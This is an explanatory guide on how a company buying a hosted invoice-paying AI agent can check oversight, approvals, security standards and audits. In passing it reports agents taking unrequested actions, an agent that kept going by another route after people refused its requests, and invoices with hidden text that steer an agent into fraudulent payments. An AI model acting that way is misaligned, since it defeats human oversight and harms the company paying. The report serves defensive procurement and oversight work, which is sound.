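People outside software development did better in a test with fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

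Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data. This resembles the company's grading, but it worked worse. The group blocked 97 of 245 excessive actions (about 40%), including all 31 covered by a "never" rule. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant asked, and then they usually agreed. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

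Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is weaker than in a fully randomised experiment. Participants also risked none of their own money or data in the simulation. Still, the result is a warning to a company whose table has "require approval" in nearly every row.

Reviewers are also poor judges of how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the faulty code passed the automatic checks, participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed faults that a failed check pointed to.

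This alertness may not last. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks involved Python rather than accounts. If clerks behave similarly, seeing one obvious fraud will do little to improve how well they review later that day.

Checking also takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. If a proper check of an invoice takes five minutes, a clerk would need five hours a day to check 60 approvals, or an hour and a quarter to check only the 15 larger payments.

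Users seem to move away from approving each step as they gain experience. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic of Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers oversee agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it live and reviewing the result. The invoice agent also runs when nobody is watching, so the company depends on limits set in advance and on a review before the bank sends the money.

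### What the approver needs to see

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) argues that human involvement helps only if people can find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively. A request that says "Approve payment to packaging supplier?" gives a clerk nothing to find. A more useful one, with invented details, might be:

```
Pay:            EUR 8,400 on 30 November
To:             the packaging supplier
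Account:        on file since March 2023, last changed: never
Order:          12,000 boxes at EUR 0.70 = EUR 8,400 (matches)
Unusual:        nothing
Can be undone:  until 29 November
```

If someone had changed the account the day before, the third line would show the change and the fifth would draw attention to it. This makes a hidden fault visible, and participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment caught the visible faults. The last line follows Salerno and colleagues' suggestion that requests show whether and how an action can be undone.

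The payment system should fill in these lines from its own records. If the agent writes them, hidden text in an invoice can make it give the clerk a reassuring explanation along with the fraudulent request. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its automated check reads so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, and a clerk needs the same protection.

A refusal also has to apply beyond the request that was refused. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. In the invented company, a clerk's refusal should lock the invoice in the payment system, so that the agent cannot split it into payments below €500.

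The company can test its reviewers by occasionally adding a false request to their queue, with the payment itself disabled. If reviewers approve four out of ten false requests, the company should give little weight to their approval when it assesses the risk.

### Whether agents should do only low-risk work

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read literally, rules out the invoice agent. But the joint guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, temporary credentials for high-impact ones, and widening an agent's access in stages. Much of this would be unnecessary if agents never did anything risky. The agencies do not explain how these recommendations fit with the limit to low-risk tasks, though they do tell organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices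 and standards mature.

Businesses may already be going further, but the evidence is mixed. TechInformed cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that up to 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. However, an application can include an agent without anyone trusting it with important work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws the opposite conclusion, based on Anthropic's February study. That study covers only Anthropic's customers. For those using its public interface, Anthropic could analyse individual tool calls but not how they combined into longer tasks.

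Wide use of agents would not make the agencies wrong. TechInformed also reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by Token Security, in which 82% of enterprises had agents in their systems that they had not known about and so could not have set sensible limits for.

A better argument for going further is that a task's risk depends on the limits around it. The invoice agent could lose €400,000 in two days without a daily limit, but only €20,000 with the bank's limit. If the bank also pays only accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit, most mistakes would send money to real suppliers, who can return it.

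The argument weakens if the limits can fail together. Suppose two safeguards each miss one bad payment in ten. If they fail independently, one bad payment in a hundred gets past both. But if the provider's software runs both the automated check and the approval screen, a single compromise could defeat both, and the second safeguard adds almost no protection. Limits also cover only the harms that someone has thought of.

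For a company like the one in the invented example, letting an agent make small payments to accounts on file seems defensible, because the bank enforces the limit and the company can test it. Letting the agent change bank details or delete records does not seem defensible. An operator of critical infrastructure has more reason to follow the agencies' guidance literally, since a failure there could harm people who had no part in the decision.

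Giving the agent access to the mailbox is harder to justify. A bank's payment cap doesn't limit what can leak from the mailbox, and the emails are sensitive however small the payments are. The company could give suppliers a new address that receives only invoices and let the agent read nothing else. If that is impractical, the company has a good reason to return to the conventional program and give the agent no access to email.

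## Turning official guidance into requirements a buyer can check

The invented company can set its own bank limit and choose which mailbox the agent reads, but it cannot control how the provider separates one customer from another, stores access tokens or records the agent's actions. It needs requirements for the provider on these points, and the joint guidance is an obvious place to look for them.

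### The guidance has 108 recommendations, mostly for other readers

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies group their recommendations by the stages of an agent's life. Their guidance has 108 bullet points across these stages, with 14 on design, 34 on development, 23 on deployment and 37 on operation. Another 14 cover future risks, and an appendix adds 18 on ordinary cyber security that should be in place first. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the total as "over 100" and notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

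The list for each stage begins with a note on its intended readers. The design list is mainly for developers and the development list is for developers and vendors, although operators "may want to reference" both when they choose an agent. The other two lists are for vendors and operators, and cover what to do once an organisation has an agent. Only one of the 108 points mentions procurement, and it refers readers to two American documents on lists of software components.

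A buyer therefore has to work from advice written for engineers. For example, the agencies recommend "robust input validation and sanitisation for all agent inputs". A developer with access to the code can act on that, but a buyer can only ask the provider, which will say it has done so.

### What a buyer could observe

The table applies the same questions to eight of the recommendations. They are a selection, so the proportions say nothing about the other hundred.

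| Recommendation | How to check | What the buyer could observe | What would count as failure | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distinct identity for each agent | Inspection | The name beside a test payment in the payment system's log | A clerk's name, or one account for several agents | The buyer |
| A list of approved tools and versions | Inspection | The list, next to the tools actually connected | A connected tool or version that is not on the list | The buyer, for the connections it can see |
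| No write access to logs | Test | An attempt to delete an entry with the agent's credentials | The entry changes or disappears | The buyer for its own logs, the provider for the rest |
| Stopping and asking a person when uncertain | Test | The agent's response to invoices with missing or contradictory details | A scheduled payment | The buyer |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Test | The agent's settings and notes after a restoration | Any part that stays in its newer state | The buyer, with the provider's help |
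| Red teaming, in which testers attack the product to find weaknesses | Provider's records | A report on the exercise | No report, or one on a different version | The provider or its outside testers |
| Attestation, or proof that the agent runs unmodified code | Provider's records | A signed measurement of the running software | A measurement that differs from the expected one | Usually only the provider |
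| Interpretability tools that show the reasoning behind decisions | Not yet defined | Unclear | Unclear | Nobody yet |

The agencies want each agent to have its own key. The log shows which name an agent uses, but two agents with different names could share a key. To check whether they do, the company can revoke the first agent's key in a test environment and see whether the second agent also stops working.

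A buyer can easily read the tool list but will find it harder to judge. The agencies want the approved tools to be "regularly verified as secure" but do not specify who should verify them, how often or against what standard. A provider could put a recent date beside every tool after very little checking.

The company usually cannot try deleting logs on the provider's servers itself, but it can export each day's entries to its own storage and compare them with the provider's copy a month later. Any difference would mean that the log had changed. The comparison would not reveal actions that the provider never recorded, because they would be missing from both copies.

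The company needs to define "uncertain" before it can test the next recommendation. A model can be wrong without showing doubt, so the definition should be based on the invoice. The company might require the agent to stop if the order number is missing, the total differs from the order by more than €1, or the supplier has two bank accounts on file. It can then submit test invoices for each case and count any scheduled payment as a failure.

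The rollback recommendation covers restoring the agent to an earlier version, not undoing its actions, so a rollback would not reverse a payment the agent had made. To test rollback, the company can plant a harmless false note in the test agent's memory, ask the provider to restore the previous day's version, and check whether the note is gone. A provider that builds on another developer's model may be unable to restore everything, because the developer may have withdrawn the old model. The agencies also want a return to "known-good" behaviour, but an agent can behave differently even with the same settings, so a restored version still needs testing.

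### Claims that depend on the provider's records

The recommendation to conduct red teaming sets no minimum effort, so a provider can meet it with an afternoon of testing by its own engineers or three months of testing by a paid outside team. The buyer can tell the difference only from the report, which should give the version tested, the test dates, the tools connected, the kinds of attack tried and the findings that remain unfixed.

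Attestation is more precise, but it proves less than a buyer might expect. In a common design, secure hardware in the server computes a hash of the software as it loads. This short fingerprint changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware signs the hash with a key that the software cannot read. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

For a hosted service, the provider normally supplies the expected value. The comparison then shows that the server is running the software the provider says it should run, but not whether that software is any good. It may also exclude the model if another company hosts it. It would not detect the false invoice attack, which didn't change any code.

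### A recommendation with no agreed result

Interpretability tools examine how a model arrives at an output. The joint guidance recommends them to make agents' decisions observable, but it names no tool and sets no standard of accuracy. A provider could display the model's own written reasoning and call that interpretability, but that reasoning may sound plausible and be false. The buyer would need a way to check whether an explanation is true, which the guidance does not provide.

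Others among the 108 have the same problem. For instance, the agencies recommend "reputation and trust scoring" for agents but give no scale or method, so if a provider gave its agent a score of 94, a buyer couldn't tell whether that was good.

Sometimes a related recommendation is easier to check. The agencies also want agents to show where the key parts of a response came from. The company can pick ten payments and ask for the order, the invoice and the tool result behind each one. A payment without a matching order record fails the check, whatever explanation the agent gives. This check does not show how the model reasoned, but an accounts department probably cares more about the source of the figures.

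### Why publish guidance before the measures exist

The agencies acknowledge in their joint guidance that methods for evaluating agents are still evolving, and that results can change with small differences in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. They write that these gaps can make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible".

That statement is about the security of the agent and its architecture as a whole, so the company can still check whether its bank refuses an €11 payment when the limit is €10. But passing a set of tests does not show that the agent will handle every email safely. Requirements are therefore easiest to check where ordinary software enforces a limit on the model, and hardest where they describe how the model itself will behave.

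There is still a good case for publishing the guidance now. The agencies say that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Organisations there cannot wait for evaluation methods to mature. Much of the advice, such as narrow permissions and separate identities, is also established practice that is useful without new evaluation methods.

Early guidance can also become a formal standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by a British technology trade association, traces one such standard to the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published in 2023, and a UK government code of practice. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, turned this work into a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard that December. If the 2023 guidelines had been delayed until tests were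 agreed, the standard would probably have taken longer.

However, a provider can now claim to follow a government document that has no pass mark. Mayer Brown notes that the guidance may influence regulators' expectations and industry standards, and suggests that companies consider it when managing risks through contracts. A clause that only required a provider to "follow the joint guidance" would be hard to enforce, because neither side could prove a breach of many of the 108 points. The buyer needs to choose the points that matter to it and agree with the provider on what would count as failing to meet them.

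### Twelve requirements and the evidence for them

The requirements below apply that approach to the invoice agent. Some come directly from the guidance, and others fill gaps in it. None of the 108 points covers whether a provider may train models on customers' data, how long it keeps that data or which subcontractors handle it. The last column lists what the buyer would still have to take on trust after seeing the evidence.

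| Requirement | Evidence to demand | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity and permissions.** Each agent has its own identity and only the permissions the buyer has approved. | A list of what each token permits, and a test payment in the buyer's log | How well the provider guards the tokens |
| **Isolation between customers.** No customer's agent can reach another customer's data, memory or credentials. | A test between two trial accounts, and an outside tester's report | Routes that nobody tried |
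| **Logs.** The buyer can export a readable record of every tool call and approval, and the agent cannot alter it. | A sample export, and a failed attempt to delete an entry | Whether the record is complete |
| **Stop.** The buyer can halt the agent and revoke its access without contacting the provider. | A timed test while the agent is working | Tasks that already run on another company's servers |
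| **Rollback.** The provider can restore earlier instructions, tools and memory, and commits to how long it keeps each version. | A restoration in a test environment | The future availability of old models |
| **Data use and retention.** The provider specifies who may see the data, whether anyone trains on it and when it deletes it. | A list of recipients and purposes, and a deletion record | Actual use and deletion |
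| **Model and instruction changes.** The provider gives notice and lets the buyer try a new version first. | Version numbers in the log, and the past year's list of changes | Changes the model developer does not announce |
| **Tool changes.** The agent gets no new tool or version without the buyer's approval. | A failed attempt to add an unlisted tool | Changes inside tools that run remotely |
| **Component list.** The provider supplies a current list of models, software and tools, with versions. | The list in a searchable format | Whether it matches the running system |
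| **Test results.** The provider shares results for the version on sale, including failures. | The full report, with the tester's name and methods | Tests the provider left out |
| **Incident history.** The provider discloses successful attacks and cases in which an agent exceeded its limits unprompted. | A dated list for the past three years | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| **Subcontractors.** The provider names every company that handles the buyer's data or credentials and gives notice of changes. | The list, with each company's role and location | The subcontractors' own security |

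With the provider's permission, the company can test isolation by opening two trial accounts. It enters an invented supplier called Zebra Cartons in one account and asks the agent in the other to find it. It also tries to open the first account's records with the second account's token. If anything about Zebra Cartons appears, isolation has failed.

A clean result covers only the routes the company tried. Such a test would not have revealed the weakness at Salesloft, where the attacker entered the provider's own cloud environment and took many customers' tokens. To check for that kind of weakness, the company needs the outside tester's report, which must cover the provider's internal systems as well as the agent.

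The company should test the stop button while the agent is working. It can submit 50 test invoices, press the button halfway through and check the payment system's log for anything the agent did afterwards, because some stop buttons might only close the conversation on the screen while a background task continues. The company should then try using the agent's old token. If the payment system still accepts it, the provider has stopped the agent but not revoked its access.

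Data use is the hardest requirement to verify from outside. The company can put an invented email address, used nowhere else, in a test invoice. A message to that address months later would show that someone had taken or passed on the data. But if no message arrived, the company would learn very little, because most misuse would never involve writing to the address.

The buyer can learn more from the written answers by comparing them. A company listed as a recipient of data should also be on the list of subcontractors. If the component list includes a model from a developer that neither list mentions, the provider needs to explain why. The buyer can also compare the incident history with press reports. Omitting an incident that newspapers covered would cast doubt on the provider's other answers.

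A buyer of this size may not get everything it asks for. When a provider refuses to supply evidence, the company can treat the claim as unproven and ask whether its own controls would contain the harm if the claim is false. For payments, the bank's limit might be enough. The company's controls can't replace isolation between customers, so a refusal to prove that isolation matters more.

### What a list of components can reveal

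A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, with details such as their versions and suppliers. The joint guidance makes only one point about procurement, in which it recommends two documents on SBOMs from CISA, the US cyber security agency. One sets out the minimum contents of an SBOM. The guidance's further reading includes a G7 paper that extends the idea to AI.

A conventional list covers software packages. For an agent, it should also cover the model, the standing instructions and the connected tools, since a change to any of them can change what the agent does. Part of the list for the invoice agent might look like this, with invented entries:

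```
component           version        supplier           runs on
language model      2026-08-14     model developer    developer's servers
orchestration       4.2.1          provider           provider's cloud
instructions        release 37     provider           provider's cloud
email connector     1.3.0          outside company    buyer's server
payment tool        not fixed      payment company    payment company's servers
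```

The list is most useful when someone discovers a flaw. If researchers announce that version 1.3.0 of the email connector leaks messages, the company can search its list, find the connector and disconnect it the same morning. Without a list, it would have to ask the provider and wait for an answer.

A list of components does not show whether they are safe. It would have shown version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, the package that secretly copied outgoing emails, as an ordinary entry. The list would have helped only after Koi Security published its warning. The payment tool in the example has no fixed version, so the list shows who supplies it but not when it changes.

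The company can check the email connector because it runs on the company's own server. It compares the hash of the installed file with the one the supplier published. For everything in the provider's cloud, it has only the provider's word that the list matches what is running. When a widely reported flaw affects a common component, the company can test whether the provider uses its own list by asking whether the agent contains that component and timing the answer. A provider with an up-to-date list should need hours rather than weeks.

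### NIST's control overlays and cyber security profile

NIST is developing overlays that are more detailed than the joint guidance. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and adapts them to a particular kind of system. Each control in the catalogue has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege, so a buyer could cite the code in a contract and both sides would know exactly which text it referred to.

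No overlay for agents exists yet. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), was last updated on 20 October 2026 and still describes the overlays for single agents and for multiple agents as proposed. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until that day, so buyers may find either name or abbreviation in a provider's documents.

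The agent overlay is also last in the planned series. NIST (2026) outlined the series in January as an introductory volume followed by separate volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents. It planned to publish drafts of the first two by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June, and to complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed. It had originally aimed for a first public draft early in that fiscal year, which began in October 2025. For predictive AI, which estimates things such as when a machine will fail, the project page still offers only the January outline. Buyers should not count on an agent overlay in 2027.

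The outline gives some idea of how testable the result will be. Each entry specifies the stage of the AI system's life, the assumptions, any changes to the control and the relevant type of attack. All 11 example controls in its summary table get additional discussion, but only one gets a change to a value that the organisation fills in, and none gets a new requirement. NIST stresses that the examples are incomplete. If the agent volume follows the same pattern, it will mostly explain how existing controls apply to agents, and buyers will still have to choose many thresholds themselves.

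The overlays are also written for organisations that already have a working security programme and NIST's control baseline for moderate-impact systems. A provider without these could adopt every control in an overlay and still lack basic protections. A buyer that cites an overlay should ask about the baseline too.

NIST's other project applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, is organised by the framework's outcomes, which are results an organisation should achieve by whatever method suits it. The profile is therefore likely to help a buyer decide which subjects to raise with a provider more than how to test the answers.

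NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the first of three working sessions in April and May. It had planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, but in mid-November the page for the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments". A provider that claims to comply with either NIST project is referring to an unfinished document.

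### ETSI's standard, which buyers can already cite

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a completed standard with 13 principles and 72 provisions covering the life of an AI system from design to disposal. National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, suggests citing it in supplier requirements and procurement.

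The standard covers AI systems in general. None of its provisions mentions agents, but some apply to them. For example, a system that interacts with other systems may have only the permissions it needs to function, and someone must assess the risk of granting them. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists several uses covered by a companion guide. Most are chatbots, research aids or fraud detection, and the closest to an agent is a hospital chatbot that schedules appointments.

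The same article reports that ETSI has mapped the standard to NIST's profile and to Singapore's AI security guidelines. It does not mention Singapore's separate framework for agentic AI, so a provider that meets the standard cannot use this mapping as evidence that it also meets that framework.

ETSI separates requirements, which use the word "shall", from recommendations, which use "should". Much of what a buyer would most like to receive falls under "should":

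| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers test what they release as part of a security assessment | Independent testers carry out security tests, and developers share the findings with operators |
| Documentation | Developers keep an audit trail of the system's design | Developers make it available to operators |
| Changes | Developers notify operators of security updates | Developers help operators evaluate model changes, for example through preview access |
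| Incidents | Developers and operators maintain and test an incident plan | They support users during an incident, through a process agreed in contracts |
| External providers | Organisations carry out due diligence on a provider | They ensure that the provider follows the standard |

A provider could meet every requirement on testing without ever showing a buyer the results. The buyer can prevent this by copying the recommendations it needs into the contract and replacing "should" with "shall". This is easier than writing new terms, because the provider may already have procedures based on the standard.

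Some of the requirements are still too broad to test. One requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" without specifying how many or how strong. No current agent could satisfy a strict reading of this, since nobody has found a complete defence against prompt injection. Another provision states that AI systems will retain a higher level of risk despite the controls. If a provider claims full compliance, a buyer should ask how it interpreted the requirement to withstand attacks and which attacks it tested.

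A companion specification, TS 104 216, is meant to provide the missing method for assessing compliance. In January 2026, techUK described it as still in development. That same month, ETSI (2026) announced a different specification, TS 104 008, for automated and continuous assessment of AI systems, arguing that a one-time audit is no longer enough for systems that keep changing. TS 104 008 sets out how to monitor compliance, but the buyer and provider still have to agree on what the agent must comply with.

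The standard is also unclear about who has to do what. It defines a "system operator" as an organisation responsible for deploying or maintaining an AI system within its infrastructure, including businesses that do this for others under contract. Both the provider of a hosted invoice agent and the company using it could fit that definition. Operators must tell end-users before updating a model. If only the company counts as the operator, it has to warn its own clerks, but the standard doesn't expressly require the provider to warn the company of a model change that is not a security update. The company can avoid this by naming the provider in the contract as the operator for every part that the provider runs.

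## What disclosures, certificates and audits establish

A provider usually answers a buyer's requirements with evidence it already has. Suppose the provider of the invoice agent sends the invented company a link to its "trust centre", a web page with badges for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Each badge should mean that an outside firm examined something, and the company needs to know what was examined, when, and whether it included the invoice agent.

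### What providers publish about their agents

Providers publish much more about their compliance certificates than about how their agents behave. Staufer and colleagues recorded this in their index of 30 agents, filling in 45 fields for each agent from public information available up to 31 December 2025. A second person reviewed every entry. The researchers opened accounts to look at the products where they could, but they did not test how any agent behaved.

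Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with 17% of entries across all 45 fields. The table shows how many agents had no public information on some of the subjects.

| Subject | Agents with nothing public, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
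| Testing by a third party | 23 |
| An AI safety or trust framework | 10 |
| Technical guardrails | 9 |
| A compliance standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | 5 |

Only four products had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a system's tests and known risks. One case study in the paper mentions only two of these cards, but the paper's main findings list all four. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because the model's developer tested it without the provider's tools, memory and instructions. Of the 13 agents that operate at the highest levels of autonomy, only these four have any published safety evaluation of the agent, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

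The invoice agent would count as an enterprise agent, the category with the largest gaps. Staufer and colleagues found nothing for 66% of the safety entries on enterprise agents, compared with 44% for chat applications. Enterprise platforms mostly treat safety as compliance and data security. HubSpot's Breeze Agents are typical. HubSpot lists certifications such as SOC 2 and says PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system. It does not publish the method or results, so a buyer can't tell what the testers attacked or what they found.

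### What an empty entry means

An empty entry means that the researchers found no public statement. The provider may still have tested its agent and kept the results private, possibly for good reasons, since a report on unfixed weaknesses would also help attackers. The researchers used "None found" for missing information and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist.

Only one of the five Chinese companies in the index had published a compliance standard, but Staufer and colleagues caution that the others may comply without documenting it publicly. Asking the companies settled few such questions. The researchers gave every company in the index four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% responded, and the companies behind just four agents sent substantive comments.

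A prospective buyer is better placed than a researcher sending a questionnaire to get evidence from a provider. The invented company can sign a confidentiality agreement and ask for the full test reports. If the provider then has nothing to show, the company learns that the provider lacks the reports rather than keeping them private, which the index could not establish.

The index is also out of date. Its website still presents the results as a snapshot of 31 December 2025, but during 2026 more audit firms began to assess agents against AIUC-1, a standard written specifically for AI agents. Some providers that had published nothing may therefore now hold an outside report.

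### Who examines what

A SOC 2 report covers a company's controls, the procedures and technical measures it uses to protect its systems. A licensed accounting firm examines the company against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period of time, typically several months, as BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance* explains.

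The two ISO standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, cover management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to handle a subject. For the AI standard, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, auditors first review the documents and the design of the management system, then evaluate how it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual checks.

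FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. An independent assessor typically tests the service against controls from NIST's catalogue, and the provider has to keep reporting on its security after approval.

| Badge | Who examines | What they examine | Period | What it leaves open about an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | A licensed accounting firm | The design of the provider's controls | One date | Whether the controls work, and how the agent behaves |
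| SOC 2 Type 2 | A licensed accounting firm | The design and operation of the controls | Usually several months | Whether the agent follows planted instructions |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | How the organisation manages information security | Three years, with annual checks | How any one product behaves |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | How the organisation manages AI | Three years, with annual checks | Whether the agent makes correct decisions |
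| FedRAMP | An independent assessor and the US government | The security controls of a cloud service | Continuing reviews after approval | Whether the agent is inside the approved service and stays within its task |

A provider could do well in all of these examinations and still have an agent that pays a fraudster. The false invoice attack works even if the provider restricts its employees' access, encrypts its data and reviews every code change, so it can succeed without any control in a typical SOC 2 report failing.

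SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits are more useful for assessing risks inside the provider's own systems, where the Salesloft Drift token theft happened. They commonly examine who can enter those systems and how quickly the provider notices an intruder, neither of which the invented company can observe from outside. A good report doesn't prove that a similar theft could not happen, but it is better evidence than the provider's own assurance.

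A provider can also include controls for its agent in a SOC 2 examination. In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain a provider's SOC 2 or ISO 27001 reports and check whether AI-specific risks were in scope. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments on a revised draft of the criteria until 15 January 2027. A provider cannot have a final SOC 2 report based on new criteria until the AICPA adopts them.

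### Reading a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 reports are often long, but the company can find most of what it needs in a few places. This invented summary brings them together:

```
System:             Accounts Platform (web application and database)
Period:             1 January to 30 June 2026
Categories:         security, confidentiality
Outside companies:  cloud host and model developer, both excluded
Customer's duties:  limit token permissions, review users each quarter
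Opinion:            unqualified
Exception:          3 of 25 former employees kept access over 24 hours
```

The system description may exclude the agent. "Accounts Platform" could be an older product that stores invoices, with the agent running on separate servers. The report also won't cover an agent launched in September if the audit period ended in June. Providers often cover the months since the last report with a "bridge letter", in which they state that nothing important has changed. The auditor does not check this letter.

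SOC 2 has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, of which only security is compulsory. Processing integrity covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation, which matters a great deal for an agent that schedules payments. This provider left it out of its audit, so the auditor expressed no opinion on whether the right invoices get paid.

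The auditor also excluded the model developer, a common arrangement known as the carve-out method. The company therefore needs a separate report on the developer, or at least an explanation of how the provider oversees it. In the line on the customer's duties, the auditor assumed that customers limit their tokens' permissions. If the company has given the agent permission to edit supplier records, that assumption is false.

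An unqualified opinion is the best result and means that the auditor found the controls adequate overall. A qualified opinion means they were adequate except in the respects the auditor names, and an adverse opinion means they were inadequate. A report with an unqualified opinion can still contain exceptions, which are individual tests that a control failed.

Here, three of the 25 former employees in the sample kept their access for too long. If the auditor chose this small sample at random, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even a sample of 25 with no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. The company should ask whether any of the three could reach the store of customers' tokens, whether they logged in after leaving, and what the provider has changed since.

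### Reading an ISO certificate

An ISO certificate is usually a page or two long, so its statement of scope is especially important. For example, the certificate of Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, confirms compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 for the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", and for its use in consulting and internal processes.

A buyer of an AI feature from a company whose certificate has this scope could not be sure that it covers the feature, because the wording fits a company whose programmers use AI to write software, even if the finished software contains no AI. The certificate also states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services", so a provider with the same certificate would be wrong to advertise an "ISO 42001-certified agent".

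The scope refers to a Statement of Applicability dated 12 March 2026, the document in which an organisation lists the standard's controls, marks those it applies and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. The buyer should ask for the provider's statement, because two organisations with the same certificate can have different controls. The auditors visited Auditdata on 2 April 2026, and the next planned check is due by 9 April 2027. A provider with a similar schedule could launch a new agent and sell it for almost a year before an auditor returned.

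National accreditation bodies check the competence of the companies that issue ISO certificates. BSI, a British certification company, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the national bodies of the United Kingdom and the Netherlands (BSI, 2025). Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for those who audit AI management systems. A certificate from an unaccredited company may look much the same, so buyers should look up the issuer in the accreditation body's register.

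### The allegations against Delve

A buyer can read a report carefully and still be misled if nobody did the work it describes. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells software for automating compliance, of supplying fake evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company also wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms approved without proper checks.

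Delve denied this, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. IANS Research notes that if the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real controls or testing. It adds that those companies may bear the liability.

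The accusation draws on a leaked spreadsheet with hundreds of clients' draft reports. ComplianceHub.Wiki calls the SOC 2 reports "essentially identical", and WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* counts 493 of 494 as nearly the same, down to a shared typing error. These similarities don't show that nobody tested the controls, because auditors reuse standard wording and a repeated typing error shows only that someone copied text. Identical test results would be harder to explain, because hundreds of companies would not all have the same number of departing employees or the same failures.

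WeMoral also reports that the startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed. Neither proves the allegations, but the case shows that a buyer should not assume a report is sound just because it has the right format.

The invented company can make some checks in an hour. It can look up the accounting firm's licence with the relevant US state and ask the firm, using contact details from the official register, to confirm that it issued this report. It can also look for details that do not fit the provider. If the provider runs everything in a rented cloud but the report describes an inspection of its own server room, that text probably came from another report.

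### AIUC-1, a standard for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the AIUC-1 certification in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes the certification's market position as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Unlike the other badges, it requires someone to attack the agent and see what the agent does.

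Certification works roughly as follows:

1. The provider decides which agents to submit. A provider with several would normally begin with the riskiest, according to Schellman, an audit firm.
2. AIUC compares the provider's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard. It then helps the provider to correct what is missing, as a description from the Cloud Security Alliance explains.
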